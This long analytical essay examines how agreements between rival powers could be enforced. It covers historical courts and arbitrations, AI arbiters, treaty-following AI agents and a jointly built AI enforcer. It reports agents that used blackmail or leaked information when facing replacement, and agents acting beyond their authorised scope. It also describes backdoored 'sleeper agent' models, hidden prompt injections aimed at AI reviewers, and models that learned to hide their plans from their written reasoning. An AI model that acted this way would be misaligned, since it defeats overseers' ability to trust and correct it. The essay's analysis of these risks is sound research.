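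Private enforcement could work while there were many chieftains of similar strength. The law provided for 39 chieftaincies, though some historians think there were once more. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families held most of them, and by the late 1250s three men held them all, each beholden to the Norwegian king. A verdict against a chieftain that powerful meant little unless his neighbours could form a coalition to match him. The Icelanders submitted to the king in 1262–64, and the law codes that followed put the crown in charge of prosecution and punishment.

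Antonsson discusses several causes for this concentration of power, including church taxes and new ideas about a ruler's duty to keep the peace, so the lack of an executive does not fully explain it. The courts had also lasted for over three centuries without an executive, but they could not stop a few families from growing so strong that they no longer had to obey the courts.

### The Alabama and the Beagle Channel

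During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the slaveholding Confederacy. One of them, the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed about 65 Northern merchant ships. The United States blamed Britain for letting it sail, and some American politicians wanted Canada as compensation.

In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. Each government chose one, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil chose one each. The treaty set out three rules on the duties of a neutral state. Britain denied that these rules had been law during the war but let the arbitrators apply them. That concession made a finding against Britain likely before the hearings began.

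The case nearly collapsed when the Americans also claimed the cost of prolonging the war, a potentially enormous sum. In June 1872 the arbitrators announced that international law gave no basis for such claims, and the United States dropped them. In September they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator refused to sign, but Britain paid within a year. The award was a few per cent of Britain's annual revenue. Britain also had the world's largest merchant fleet, so it stood to gain from a rule against arming raiders in neutral ports.

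A century later, Argentina and Chile asked for a ruling on their border in the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. Five judges of the International Court of Justice heard the case under a treaty that named the British Crown as formal arbiter. In 1977 they awarded three disputed islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, to Chile. Argentina's military government feared that the islands would let Chile claim large areas of the Atlantic. In January 1978 it declared the award void, arguing among other things that the judges had gone beyond the question put to them.

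By December 1978 Argentina was about to invade. Pope John Paul II offered to mediate, and his envoy persuaded both governments to pull back. In 1980 the pope proposed leaving the islands to Chile while limiting its rights at sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina's rulers did not. They lost the Falklands War in 1982 and gave up power the next year. The elected government that followed put a settlement to a referendum, won about 80% of the vote, and signed the treaty in November 1984. Chile kept the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed waters.

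The pope had no more power to enforce a settlement than the judges, but as a mediator he could go beyond their question of who owned the islands. He could add rights to the sea to the bargain and offer Argentina what it cared about most. Argentina's change of government probably mattered at least as much, since the generals had turned down similar terms.

### How often states obey the International Court

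The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can turn only to the Security Council to enforce its judgments, and five states have a veto there. Ginsburg and McAdams put compliance with its judgments at roughly two-thirds. Aloysius Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007), however, found substantial compliance in nearly all recent cases, though some states were slow or did only part of what the Court required.

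In 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded the Aouzou Strip, a desert border region, to Chad, and Libya withdrew its soldiers within four months while UN observers watched. Nigeria at first refused to accept a 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon. It began to withdraw only in 2006, after the UN Secretary-General brokered an agreement that the United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed. The United States rejected the Court's 1986 ruling against its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

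These figures probably make the Court look more effective than it is, because states rarely submit disputes they cannot bear to lose. Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that tribunals work best when they depend on the states that appoint them, since judges who ignore the parties' interests soon have no cases. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied that several highly independent courts, especially in Europe, were very effective. However, the European courts judge states that already share institutions and many values.

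The losers who obeyed had usually agreed to the particular case and could survive losing it. Britain kept its empire, and Libya kept its oilfields. They would also have lost something they valued by defying the ruling, such as good relations with a rising power. Argentina rejected the Beagle ruling even though the judge was respected and few people lived on the islands, so neither a respected judge nor a small prize was enough to secure obedience. Pagan Icelanders are the nearest match to a rival value system, and they gave up much more than a border region. They obeyed while a foreign king was threatening their countrymen, and they soon lost the few practices the ruling had let them keep.

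### Forethought's AI arbiter

Forethought suggests that advanced AI could settle disputes between people who cannot find a judge they both trust. In its example, Ava and Ben bet on whether moral realism (roughly, the view that there are objective moral facts) is correct. They choose a model in advance, perhaps one that does not exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They also agree on the exact wording of the question, when to ask it, and tests of the model's fairness, openness and rigour. The model then considers the state of the debate, reasons about it at length, and rules for one of them or cancels the bet.

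According to Forethought, such a model would have no personal ties to the parties, its biases might be easier to audit than a person's, and it could earn a reputation by answering many similar questions. The parties could also let a later model void the whole deal if it judged that they had agreed to it unwisely.

Forethought proposes that AI models judge disputes between individuals, who can also use courts. It treats great powers separately because they have no higher authority to enforce a ruling. A model could still judge disputes between them, but it would not supply the incentives to comply, such as those that led Britain to pay the Alabama claims award in 1873.

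### What experiments have measured

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the opposite was true of the judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they reported that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a different experiment, while federal judges did so about half the time.

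Rivals might welcome a judge that follows the text and ignores which party is more appealing. But human judges sometimes depart from a rule because it gives an absurd result, and a treaty on the division of space will have to be applied to many cases that its drafters never imagined.

Language models have been inconsistent in answering legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models 500 questions based on real cases several times each, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. The models' choice of winner changed between runs in about a tenth to a half of the cases, depending on the model. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that small changes in the wording of a question could change how models interpreted legal language. Newer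 models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the rates are out of date, but rivals who want to rely on a model can repeat the tests on it.

Models can also be biased in ways unrelated to the merits. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two competing answers only 65% of the time when the answers swapped places. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to prefer text they wrote, which would favour a party whose lawyers used the same model as the court.

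Some of these faults have simple remedies. The parties can run every case in both orders, repeat it many times and throw out any verdict that changes. They can also use a panel of models, although the models' errors are not independent. If they were, three models that each err in 10% of cases would reach a wrong majority verdict in under 3%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

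Deliberate manipulation may be a worse problem than bias. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. A party could also practise on a copy of the judge. If the model detects 99% of disguised breaches and its errors are independent, a party that privately tries 500 disguises has a 99% chance of finding one that the model misses. Keeping the model secret until the hearing would prevent this, but would also prevent the parties from testing it for fairness. They could have outsiders run the tests, or draw the judge by lot from a large group of models that both sides have approved.

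### AI in commercial arbitration

Commercial arbitrators have begun to use AI for simpler disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction cases. Both parties must consent, and they can check the system's summary of their arguments before it assesses the claims. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft award, changes it if necessary and signs it. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of disputes in 2026.

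Arbitrus, a start-up's service, aims to have software decide the case itself. Professional bodies are more cautious. In its 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advised arbitrators not to hand over their decision-making to AI. That year, a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a California court to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it.

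These services can show whether people accept an AI's reasoning in a small dispute. They show little about whether people would obey a judge who cannot enforce a ruling, because a builder who ignores an award can expect the winner to ask a court to enforce it.

### Bargaining over the model and the question

Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and the prompt. They could bargain over these as hard as over the resources. If tests suggest that one model would rule for the first party 55% of the time and another 45%, then in a dispute over 1,000 units the choice between them is worth 100 units on average.

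The wording of the question can matter more. In Tomasik's example, painless simulations probably do not count as preserved wildlife if the question mentions "living animals", but they may if it mentions "the behaviour and appearance of wild ecosystems". The parties settle much of the dispute by choosing the words, as Britain and the United States did when they wrote rules for the Geneva arbitrators.

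Rivals can make this bargaining easier by each striking out the candidates they most distrust, or by having one side list acceptable models and the other choose. They can also write the question before either knows which answer it will want, as Thorgeir had both sides accept a single law before he announced what it was. Writing the question in advance is harder for a treaty meant to last centuries, because most of its disputes will concern things nobody can yet describe.

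The parties must also choose between a current model and a future one. They can test a current model and publish a digital fingerprint of it so that nobody can replace it later, but after several decades of progress, their own AI systems could probably deceive it easily. If they agree to use a future model instead, they have to trust its developer, who will probably be subject to one party's laws.

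### Whether an arbiter can be neutral between value systems

Developers train a model to prefer some answers to others, and the text it learns from already favours some views. Maarten Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), had models describe about 4,000 political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions were. The ratings differed between Chinese and Western models and with the language of the question. A model that both Washington and Beijing considered neutral would have to come from a developer whose models don't fit this pattern, or from a joint project.

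The parties can test for simple favouritism by swapping their names in a case and checking that the verdict swaps too. This works for two claims of the same kind, such as rival claims to a mine, but not when one party wants land for worship and the other wants it for wildlife, because swapping the names also changes what each is asking for. The arbiter needs some scale of value to say which use matters more, or even which loss is larger, and the parties disagree about the scale.

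Testing may also miss a deliberate bias. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Someone could build an arbiter that is fair in every test but favours one side when a certain phrase appears in a real case.

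An agreement can limit its arbiter to questions of fact, as the Peace of Westphalia did with its 1624 reference date. An AI arbiter could measure how much energy each party uses or count the probes it has launched. Parties with opposed values can check such answers against the same evidence. But somebody must first express those values in measurable terms, and a fixed measure will eventually fit the parties' real concerns badly.

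An arbiter may not need to be perfectly neutral on questions that cannot be reduced to facts, because each party could accept some bias if it still expected to do better than by fighting. A panel could include one model chosen by each side and a third that both accept, much like the tribunal in Geneva. The third model would cast the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed, so the parties would argue mostly about which model to choose for that role.

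### A verdict and no penalty

An AI arbiter could improve detection as well as judgment. It could read every sensor log and shipping record, and reach in days the kind of finding that took the United States and the Soviet Union six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar. It might also examine secrets that no state would show a foreign inspector. Both sides could let a copy of the model into a closed facility, allow it to report only whether the host was complying, and then erase the copy. The host could still deceive it with false data, so the parties would need an independent way to check that data.

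None of this makes anyone act on the verdict. If AI raised detection and judgment from 80% to 99% each, an enforcer that still acted on 80% of verdicts would punish 78% of breaches instead of about half. But if there were no enforcer and outsiders acted on only 10% of verdicts, they would punish fewer than 10% of breaches. With no future cooperation at stake, the penalty would then have to be about ten times the gain from a breach to deter it.

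The parties could deposit something valuable in advance and let the arbiter decide who gets it back. Forethought mentions such escrow for private deals, but points out that it cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. Two powers with 10 units each could not deposit enough to deter a bid for 10,000. The parties could instead give the arbiter control over resources as they acquired them, or over weapons, much as medieval Genoa hired outside magistrates who brought their own soldiers. The arbiter could then punish a breach, but each party would have a much stronger reason to try to capture the arbiter.

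## AI agents built to obey a treaty

A ruler who decides to break an agreement needs soldiers and clerks to carry out the decision, and some of them may refuse. Governments have strengthened this check by having them swear loyalty to a constitution rather than to a person. If AI systems take over most of that work, the parties to an agreement could build those systems to refuse orders that violate it, and an attempted breach would fail.

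### Soldiers sworn to a constitution

The German state of Hesse-Kassel required its army officers to swear an oath to the constitution of 1831. In 1850 its ruler, Elector Frederick William, tried to collect taxes that his parliament had not approved. Judges and tax officials refused to cooperate, so he declared a state of war. In October, 241 of his 277 officers kept their oath by asking to resign rather than act against the constitution. But the elector appealed to the German Confederation, a league of German states. Bavarian and Austrian troops, who had sworn no such oath, occupied the country, and in 1852 he imposed a new constitution.

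Soldiers of the German republic founded in 1919 also swore loyalty to its constitution, but the army stood by in 1933 while Hitler dismantled the constitution. That December the government dropped it from the oath. On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, the defence minister had the soldiers swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Hardly any refused, and some officers later gave this oath as their reason for not joining plots against him.

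The elector got around his soldiers' oath by finding soldiers who had not taken it, and Hitler's government rewrote the oath its soldiers took. A government that owned AI agents could copy either method, by keeping some unrestricted agents in reserve or by retraining the restricted ones.

### How a treaty-following agent would decide

In *Treaty-Following AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that follow their owner's instructions except where doing so would breach a named treaty. An agent here is an AI system that can pursue a difficult goal without detailed instructions. The idea adapts an earlier proposal for agents that obey domestic law.

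The main danger the paper describes is AI agents that are loyal but lawless, which it calls henchmen. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it thought 
this would benefit its state. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach and might assume that someone had, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. Human officials sometimes leak secrets, refuse orders on moral grounds or fear prosecution, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

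In the simplest design, the agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions it might breach and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other law or the rulings of a body the treaty names. It then estimates the chance that the action would be a breach, and refuses if that chance exceeds a limit the parties have set. To save time and money, agents could reason this way only when a goal or step looked doubtful, or reuse other agents' reasoning from similar cases.

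Setting a limit on the acceptable risk of a breach would be difficult. If agents may act whenever the chance of a breach is 5% or less, a state that gives them 1,000 orders, each with a 5% chance of a breach, can expect about 50 breaches even though every agent has followed its rules.

An agent that obeyed the treaty only because a breach would bring sanctions on its state would still be a henchman, and would cheat once the sanctions looked weak. A treaty-following agent would refuse to breach the treaty even when the gain exceeded the expected losses from punishment and reduced cooperation. Such agents might therefore partly replace an enforcer.

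### Who interprets the treaty and who answers for mistakes

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. These rules also apply as customary law to states that never joined the convention, such as the United States. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty. An AI agent could therefore use the convention's rules to interpret a treaty and govern its own conduct, although its interpretation would not bind anyone else.

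The parties could instead write their own rules of interpretation and set up a body to settle doubtful cases. They would have to agree on its members, as with any arbiter. But if the agents followed its rulings automatically, a government that lost a case could no longer simply ignore the ruling.

Without a shared body, each side's agents may favour their owner's reading of the treaty. Developers often train language models on human approval, which can teach the models to tell users what they want to hear. The ecologists' agents might sincerely conclude that a painless simulation is not wildlife, while the welfarists' agents conclude that it is. The parties could reduce such disputes by writing a very long treaty, since agents can search thousands of pages quickly. It could set out separate duties for individual data centres or military bases and close likely loopholes in advance. However,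 a longer treaty is more likely to contradict itself and takes longer to negotiate.

It is unclear who would be responsible if an agent breached the treaty anyway. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for its official organs and for people acting under its direction or control. The commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi think an agent's breach could still meet this requirement, because people deploy the agents and give them instructions.

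One proposal is to treat an agent's acts as those of its state without making the agent a legal person, since a separate legal status would blur the state's own responsibility. The treaty would also name the agents it covers, because an agent might otherwise reason that treaties bind only states and that it is free to ignore them.

Clear responsibility would also help when each side polices its own members. After a breach, the victim would not have to find out whether the other government had ordered it or merely lost control of its agents, because that government would owe a remedy either way.

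### An order to exceed the agreed share

Suppose two powers have agreed that each will double in size every year, and one government orders its agents to grow faster.

If the treaty restricts all of a government's agents, and they work as intended, they will refuse an order to violate it. The government could use people instead, but they would be slow if AI already ran most of the economy. It could also divide the order into innocent-looking tasks, so that one agent buys steel and another surveys a site, and neither knows what the tasks add up to. The agents would therefore need an accurate account of everything the state owns before they could judge even a small request.

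The government could also leave the treaty, and every agent would then be free to carry out the order. The agents' restraint would last only as long as the notice period for withdrawal, which was six months under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

If most of the agents follow the treaty, the others can secretly build up a surplus. For example, they might triple the resources they control each year while the rest keep to the agreed doubling.

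| Share of the state's resources that unrestricted agents control at the start | Years until the state is twice its agreed size |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5.9 |
| 1% | 11.4 |
| 0.1% | 17.0 |

Cutting the unrestricted share to a tenth delays the breach by only about six years, because the secret part grows exponentially. If the same growth rates were per month instead of per year, the delay would be about six months. Restricting most agents therefore gives inspectors time to find the rest, but the agreement will fail if they do not.

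The table assumes that the treaty-following agents neither help nor hinder the breach, but their jobs can matter as much as their number. They would slow the secret project's growth if they ran the power grid and the chip factories and refused to supply it. If they took over the state's ordinary work, they would free the unrestricted agents to concentrate on the breach.

A treaty that covers only some kinds of agents may be easy to breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe three possible scopes: agents in certain fields, all agents that a state deploys, or all agents operating from its territory. The first would let a government give the forbidden task to another department. Even the second would leave out the agents of private companies, which cannot sign treaties. A state could promise to regulate those agents by law, or use treaty-following agents to police them.

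### Systems that punish their own side

A party could also set up a penalty against itself for breaking the agreement. Forethought suggests that each power put the terms of the deal into AI-controlled systems that could damage its own side enough to deter it from defecting. This differs from automated retaliation, in which a party's system punishes its rival.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a version called automatic degradation. If sensors detected that the United States had launched a first strike, the system would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting off power to military data centres. A 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme included a similarly automatic penalty. Once a participant in the nuclear deal reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain,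 France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. But states still had to apply them, and Russia and China rejected the move.

Disabling the tools a power needs to bid for the future prize would deter it better than destroying its present wealth, which is tiny compared with that prize. Losing the tools would make the bid less likely to succeed.

Suppose, as in Forethought's example, that a failed bid would leave the offender with a single unit. A power with linear utility and a 90% chance of winning would hold back if the system had at least a 45% chance of stopping the bid. A power with logarithmic utility would hold back even with a 99% chance of winning if the system had a 7% chance of stopping the bid.

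The system has to be hard to fool. A state planning a breach would try to hide it from the sensors, while its rival could try to fake a breach so that the state disarmed itself. A manual override would protect against false alarms, but a government could also use it during a real breach.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after someone attacks their owner. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the arsenal, since their owner could attack with the rest. The parties would also have to agree on how the weapons detect an attack, and each side would favour tests that it secretly knew how to cheat. A missile that shut down whenever it entered the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

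### Promises from a state that is about to win

AI agents built to obey a treaty matter most when one side is pulling ahead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not destroy their independence even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If the United States could not persuade them, a rival might start a war while it still had a chance of winning, like the declining state in Fearon's model.

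Simply spending money on reassurance would prove little. A state that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would also pay. A cost helps only if the state incurs it by breaking the promise. In their model, an aggressive state keeps its word only if

m ≥ V

where m is the cost that a breach would trigger and V is what the state would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is probably too small a cost, since a dominant state would depend less on what others thought of it.

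The United States could raise m by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the treaty. This partly answers the objection that states cannot deposit wealth they do not yet have, because the number of chips abroad could rise as the economy grew. A dominant state might try to take the chips by force, so the host would have to be ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack.

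Intentions can change too. A rival might trust the current president but fear the next one, or expect any government to become more aggressive once it could win easily. Patell and Guest suggest several weaker measures that the United States could combine, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, and writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

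They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would destroy the rival's independence if it did. The overall danger is 10%. If the rival would go to war over a danger of 8%, measures that cut the 40% chance to 30% would keep the peace, because the overall danger would fall to 7.5%. But the rival would still see a 30% chance of losing its independence if the United States gained the advantage, which is a weak basis for a permanent division.

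### Leskelä's classification

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by Leskelä from around 2020, categorizes the ways advanced AI systems might make believable promises to one another.

| Method | How it would make a promise believable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Others can read the system's code or inner workings | Current training produces opaque systems, and one could arrange a betrayal before others examine it |
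| Central arbitrator | A far more powerful system, built jointly, checks whether promises are sincere | It would be expensive and might still fail to understand the others |
| Trust network | Systems vouch for others that they understand through similar design or shared history | The necessary links may not exist |
| Automatic mechanism | A simple device responds to a fixed trigger | It cannot express complex terms and may respond to a false alarm |
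| Delegation | A party appoints an agent whose aims differ from its own | Others must already believe that the agent has those aims |
| Repetition and punishment | Cheats lose future partners or suffer penalties | A system may be honest while the stakes are low and cheat once they are high |

Treaty-following agents are a form of delegation. The standard example is a company whose owners judge its manager by whether the company stays in the market rather than by profit, so that competitors expect the company to fight for its position. This works only if the competitors know the manager's instructions and believe the owners will not change them.

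Leskelä also expects believable promises of cooperation to be easier to make than believable threats. Most of these methods need some effort from the other side, and a victim has no reason to help an extortionist prove that a threat is real. Simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, because they work well for threats but cannot handle complicated agreements.

She suggests that the first highly capable systems may be bad at making commitments, and that later ones may redesign themselves to be easier to understand. This would be a problem for Forethought's plan, because it requires the powers to sign before they know who will win.

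### What the other side has to check

A rival first has to know that the agents will behave as their owner claims. Tests can show what an agent does in the cases inspectors think of, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. Its written reasoning is also an unreliable guide. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which researchers penalised models for openly planning misconduct, and the models learned to leave the plans out of their reasoning. Other researchers found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of international law and then fail to use it. The proposal assumes that an agent can reflect on a legal question and then refuse, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies as a technical gap.

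Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states might accept agents whose reasoning they could not follow, provided the agents gave acceptable answers under severe testing. They concede that current agents are too unreliable for this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that with a few years of research, developers could probably design the systems of that time to refuse treaty violations. They thought this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

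The rival also has to know that no unrestricted agents remain in reserve, like the Bavarian troops in 1850. Checking this is harder than examining a known system, because inspectors would have to account for nearly all the advanced chips in the country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Such records could show what a declared data centre had done, but inspectors would still have to find the undeclared ones.

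Finally, the owner must not be able to retrain the agents. A government could alter a model inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing, whereas the German army's change of oath in 1934 was public. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo common forms of safety training. Inspectors could check that the model in use has the same code and weights as the one they tested. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the secure hardware for this check may not withstand an attack by a powerful state.

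Even if nobody alters the agents, they may help build successors that do not follow the treaty. Patell and Guest consider having each generation of agents refuse to work on the next unless the new one has the same restriction. This would probably be very hard to do, and it would make the systems resist correction. If the treaty contained a serious mistake, or the agents misunderstood it, their owners might be unable to fix the agents.

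Another approach puts the restriction outside the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a framework for enforcing agreed limits whenever an agent interacts with a system, so neither party has to inspect or trust the other's agents. Rivals could use something like this for a shared register of resources or a jointly run data centre, but it would do little to stop a state from using its own agents on its own machines.

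### How well current agents keep to their limits

By late 2026, developers had reported several cases of agents acting outside their authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for this reason. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite earlier tests in which leading AI agents used blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or when their company changed direction, often despite direct orders not to.

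In these cases people wanted the agents to respect the limits, and some agents still broke them. A treaty would have to work even when owners wanted their agents to break it. A state that ran many copies of one model would also risk having them all fail together.

These incidents are not enough to estimate how often agents would break a treaty, because nobody had trained the agents to follow one and some of the failures happened in artificial tests. Later systems may be more reliable, and developers may discover some problems before release. But greater reliability on ordinary tasks would not show that an agent would keep a treaty, because an agent that always stays within its authorised scope may simply be obeying its owner. A treaty-following agent must refuse when the government that owns it orders it to break the treaty, even after that government has spent months privately testing which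 wording the agent will accept.

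## A jointly built AI enforcer

A treaty-following agent belongs to one of the parties, which can try to retrain it or work around it. The rivals could instead build one system together and give it enough force to punish either of them. Nobody has built such a system, but communities have sometimes appointed a human enforcer over themselves. The closest precedent is medieval Genoa, where two armed clans accepted an outsider as governor.

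### The podestà of Genoa

Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. Avner Greif's *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (1994) treats the city's political institutions as agreements that had to be self-enforcing. His later chapter *Building a State* focuses on the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, two clans whose men and money the commune needed for any large undertaking.

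For half a century each clan deterred the other from seizing Genoa, but both gave up trade to do so. Genoa could grow rich through trading privileges, such as ports and lower customs duties, which foreign rulers granted in return for naval help or neutrality. But every new privilege made the city more valuable to seize, so each clan had to spend more on soldiers and towers to deter the other. Once this extra defence cost a clan more than the extra trade was worth, the clan stopped helping to win privileges. Pisa had at most 60% of Genoa's population, but a single clan dominated it and had no equal to fear. By 1154 Pisa had privileges from Spain to Byzantium.

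Starting in 1154, a threat from the German emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, made the Genoese clans cooperate, and the city won privileges around the Mediterranean. When the threat faded in 1164, the clans had a much richer city to fight over, and they fought civil wars from 1164 to 1169 and from 1189 to 1194.

In 1194 Barbarossa's son, Emperor Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for the conquest of Sicily. The Carmadinos withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one. Henry's agent then proposed that an outsider govern the city as podestà, and both clans accepted. The first podestà was Henry's man, and he died during the campaign. The Genoese chose his successor without asking Henry. He threatened to treat them as rebels, but they kept choosing the podestà themselves.

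A podestà commanded the troops, judged cases and ran the administration, usually for one year. He brought his own soldiers and judges. A council drawn from the city's districts selected him, and the rules barred him and his close relatives from marrying, trading, buying property or even socialising in Genoa. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any offences. He then had to stay away for several years. The pay was generous, but he could expect to receive it only if no clan had taken over the city by the end of his term.

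### Strong enough to tip a fight

The podestà had to be strong enough to decide a fight between the clans but too weak to rule without them. Suppose the larger force always wins, each clan has 10 units of strength, and the podestà has 3. If one clan attacks the other, the podestà sides with the defender, and the attacker loses to their combined 13 units. The podestà cannot seize the city, because either clan alone could defeat him.

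The podestà's weakness also made him hard to bribe. A clan could promise him a fortune to change sides, but once it had won, it would pay him no more than the cost of fighting him. Because he had only 3 units, that cost was less than his salary. He would defend an attacked clan only if it also defended itself.

In this simplified version, the enforcer's strength must exceed the difference between the rivals' strengths but stay below the strength of the weaker one. If one rival is at least twice as strong as the other, no enforcer can meet both conditions.

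Genoa prospered under the podestà. According to *Building a State*, long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% over the previous three decades, and by 1314 it was more than 46 times its level in 1160. It is uncertain how much of this growth the podestà caused. The historian Vito Vitale saw him as a hired administrator and thought the gains from cooperation kept the peace. Greif objects that the same gains had not prevented civil war under the consuls. The rules that kept the podestà weak and friendless fit Greif's model well, though they would also have made sense for a city that feared only corruption.

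### How the arrangement ended

The podestà had no reason to weaken the clans, because his post depended on the balance between them. The clans kept their towers and brought up their sons to take revenge. Feuds led to killings in churches, and some clans asked the pope for permission to build private churches. Rich families outside the old clans formed their own armed factions.

As Genoa grew richer, the reward for seizing it increased, while the punishment that a podestà could impose did not. After 1311 the city tried stronger rulers, starting with the king of Germany, and by 1339 the podestà could no longer keep order. Thirty-nine revolts and civil wars followed over the next two centuries. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, ask how an institution can bring about its own demise. The podestà did so by keeping the peace long enough for Genoa to become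 much more rewarding to seize, while leaving the clans armed.

### Enforcers that states built over themselves

The American states built a permanent enforcer in 1787. Under their first constitution, Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not make them comply, and they paid well under half of the money it requested. An early plan at the Philadelphia convention would have let the union use force against a state that failed in its duties. James Madison objected that this would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. The final Constitution let the federal government tax and prosecute individuals, so it seldom had to confront a whole state.

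Madison also expected that the states could resist a federal government that abused its power. In *The Federalist* (1788) he estimated that the federal government could raise at most 30,000 soldiers, against nearly half a million militiamen. The regular army still had only about 16,000 men in 1860. When eleven states seceded, the Union defeated them with volunteers from the loyal states. Until then the federal government had been in something like the podestà's position, able to win with much of the country behind it but not against all of it.

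That changed as the federal army grew. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent paratroopers to protect the students. No state can now resist Washington by force. Elections and courts still limit federal power, but they depend on officials and soldiers who will obey a court or refuse an illegal order.

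The European Union can take money from its members, but it has no army to use against them. Since 1993 its Court of Justice has been able to fine states that ignore its judgments. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Such penalties work only on states that want to remain members, and a state can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

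Forethought points out that European governments gradually merged functions such as trade policy, competition rules and, for many members, the currency. One explicit aim was to make conflict less thinkable by making them depend on each other. Great powers could likewise merge functions they now duplicate. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that powers that might otherwise race to build the most advanced AI should develop it together.

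Both federations had easier starting conditions than rival value systems would have. The American states had just won a war together, and the European project developed under American military protection. Even so, the Americans' disagreement over slavery ended in civil war.

### How rivals would build one

In Forethought's version, the United States and China would create an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to enforce their deal. This military would need enough force to deter either country from defecting.

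The two governments would first agree on how to divide resources, what counts as a breach and the penalty for each kind. Engineers from both countries would then design the controlling AI and train it at a site both sides could watch, checking the code, the training data and the chips. Each side would test the AI with staged breaches, including some that the side running the test appeared to commit. They would store the finished system so that nobody could change it without both governments' consent. They would give it weapons, or control over launch sites and power supplies, only after completing these steps, and would reduce their own forces until the AI's threats became believable.

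Joint construction makes it easier to find what a builder may have hidden in an AI, which is one part of verification. An engineer who has watched every stage of the work has fewer places to search than an inspector who examines a rival's existing AI.

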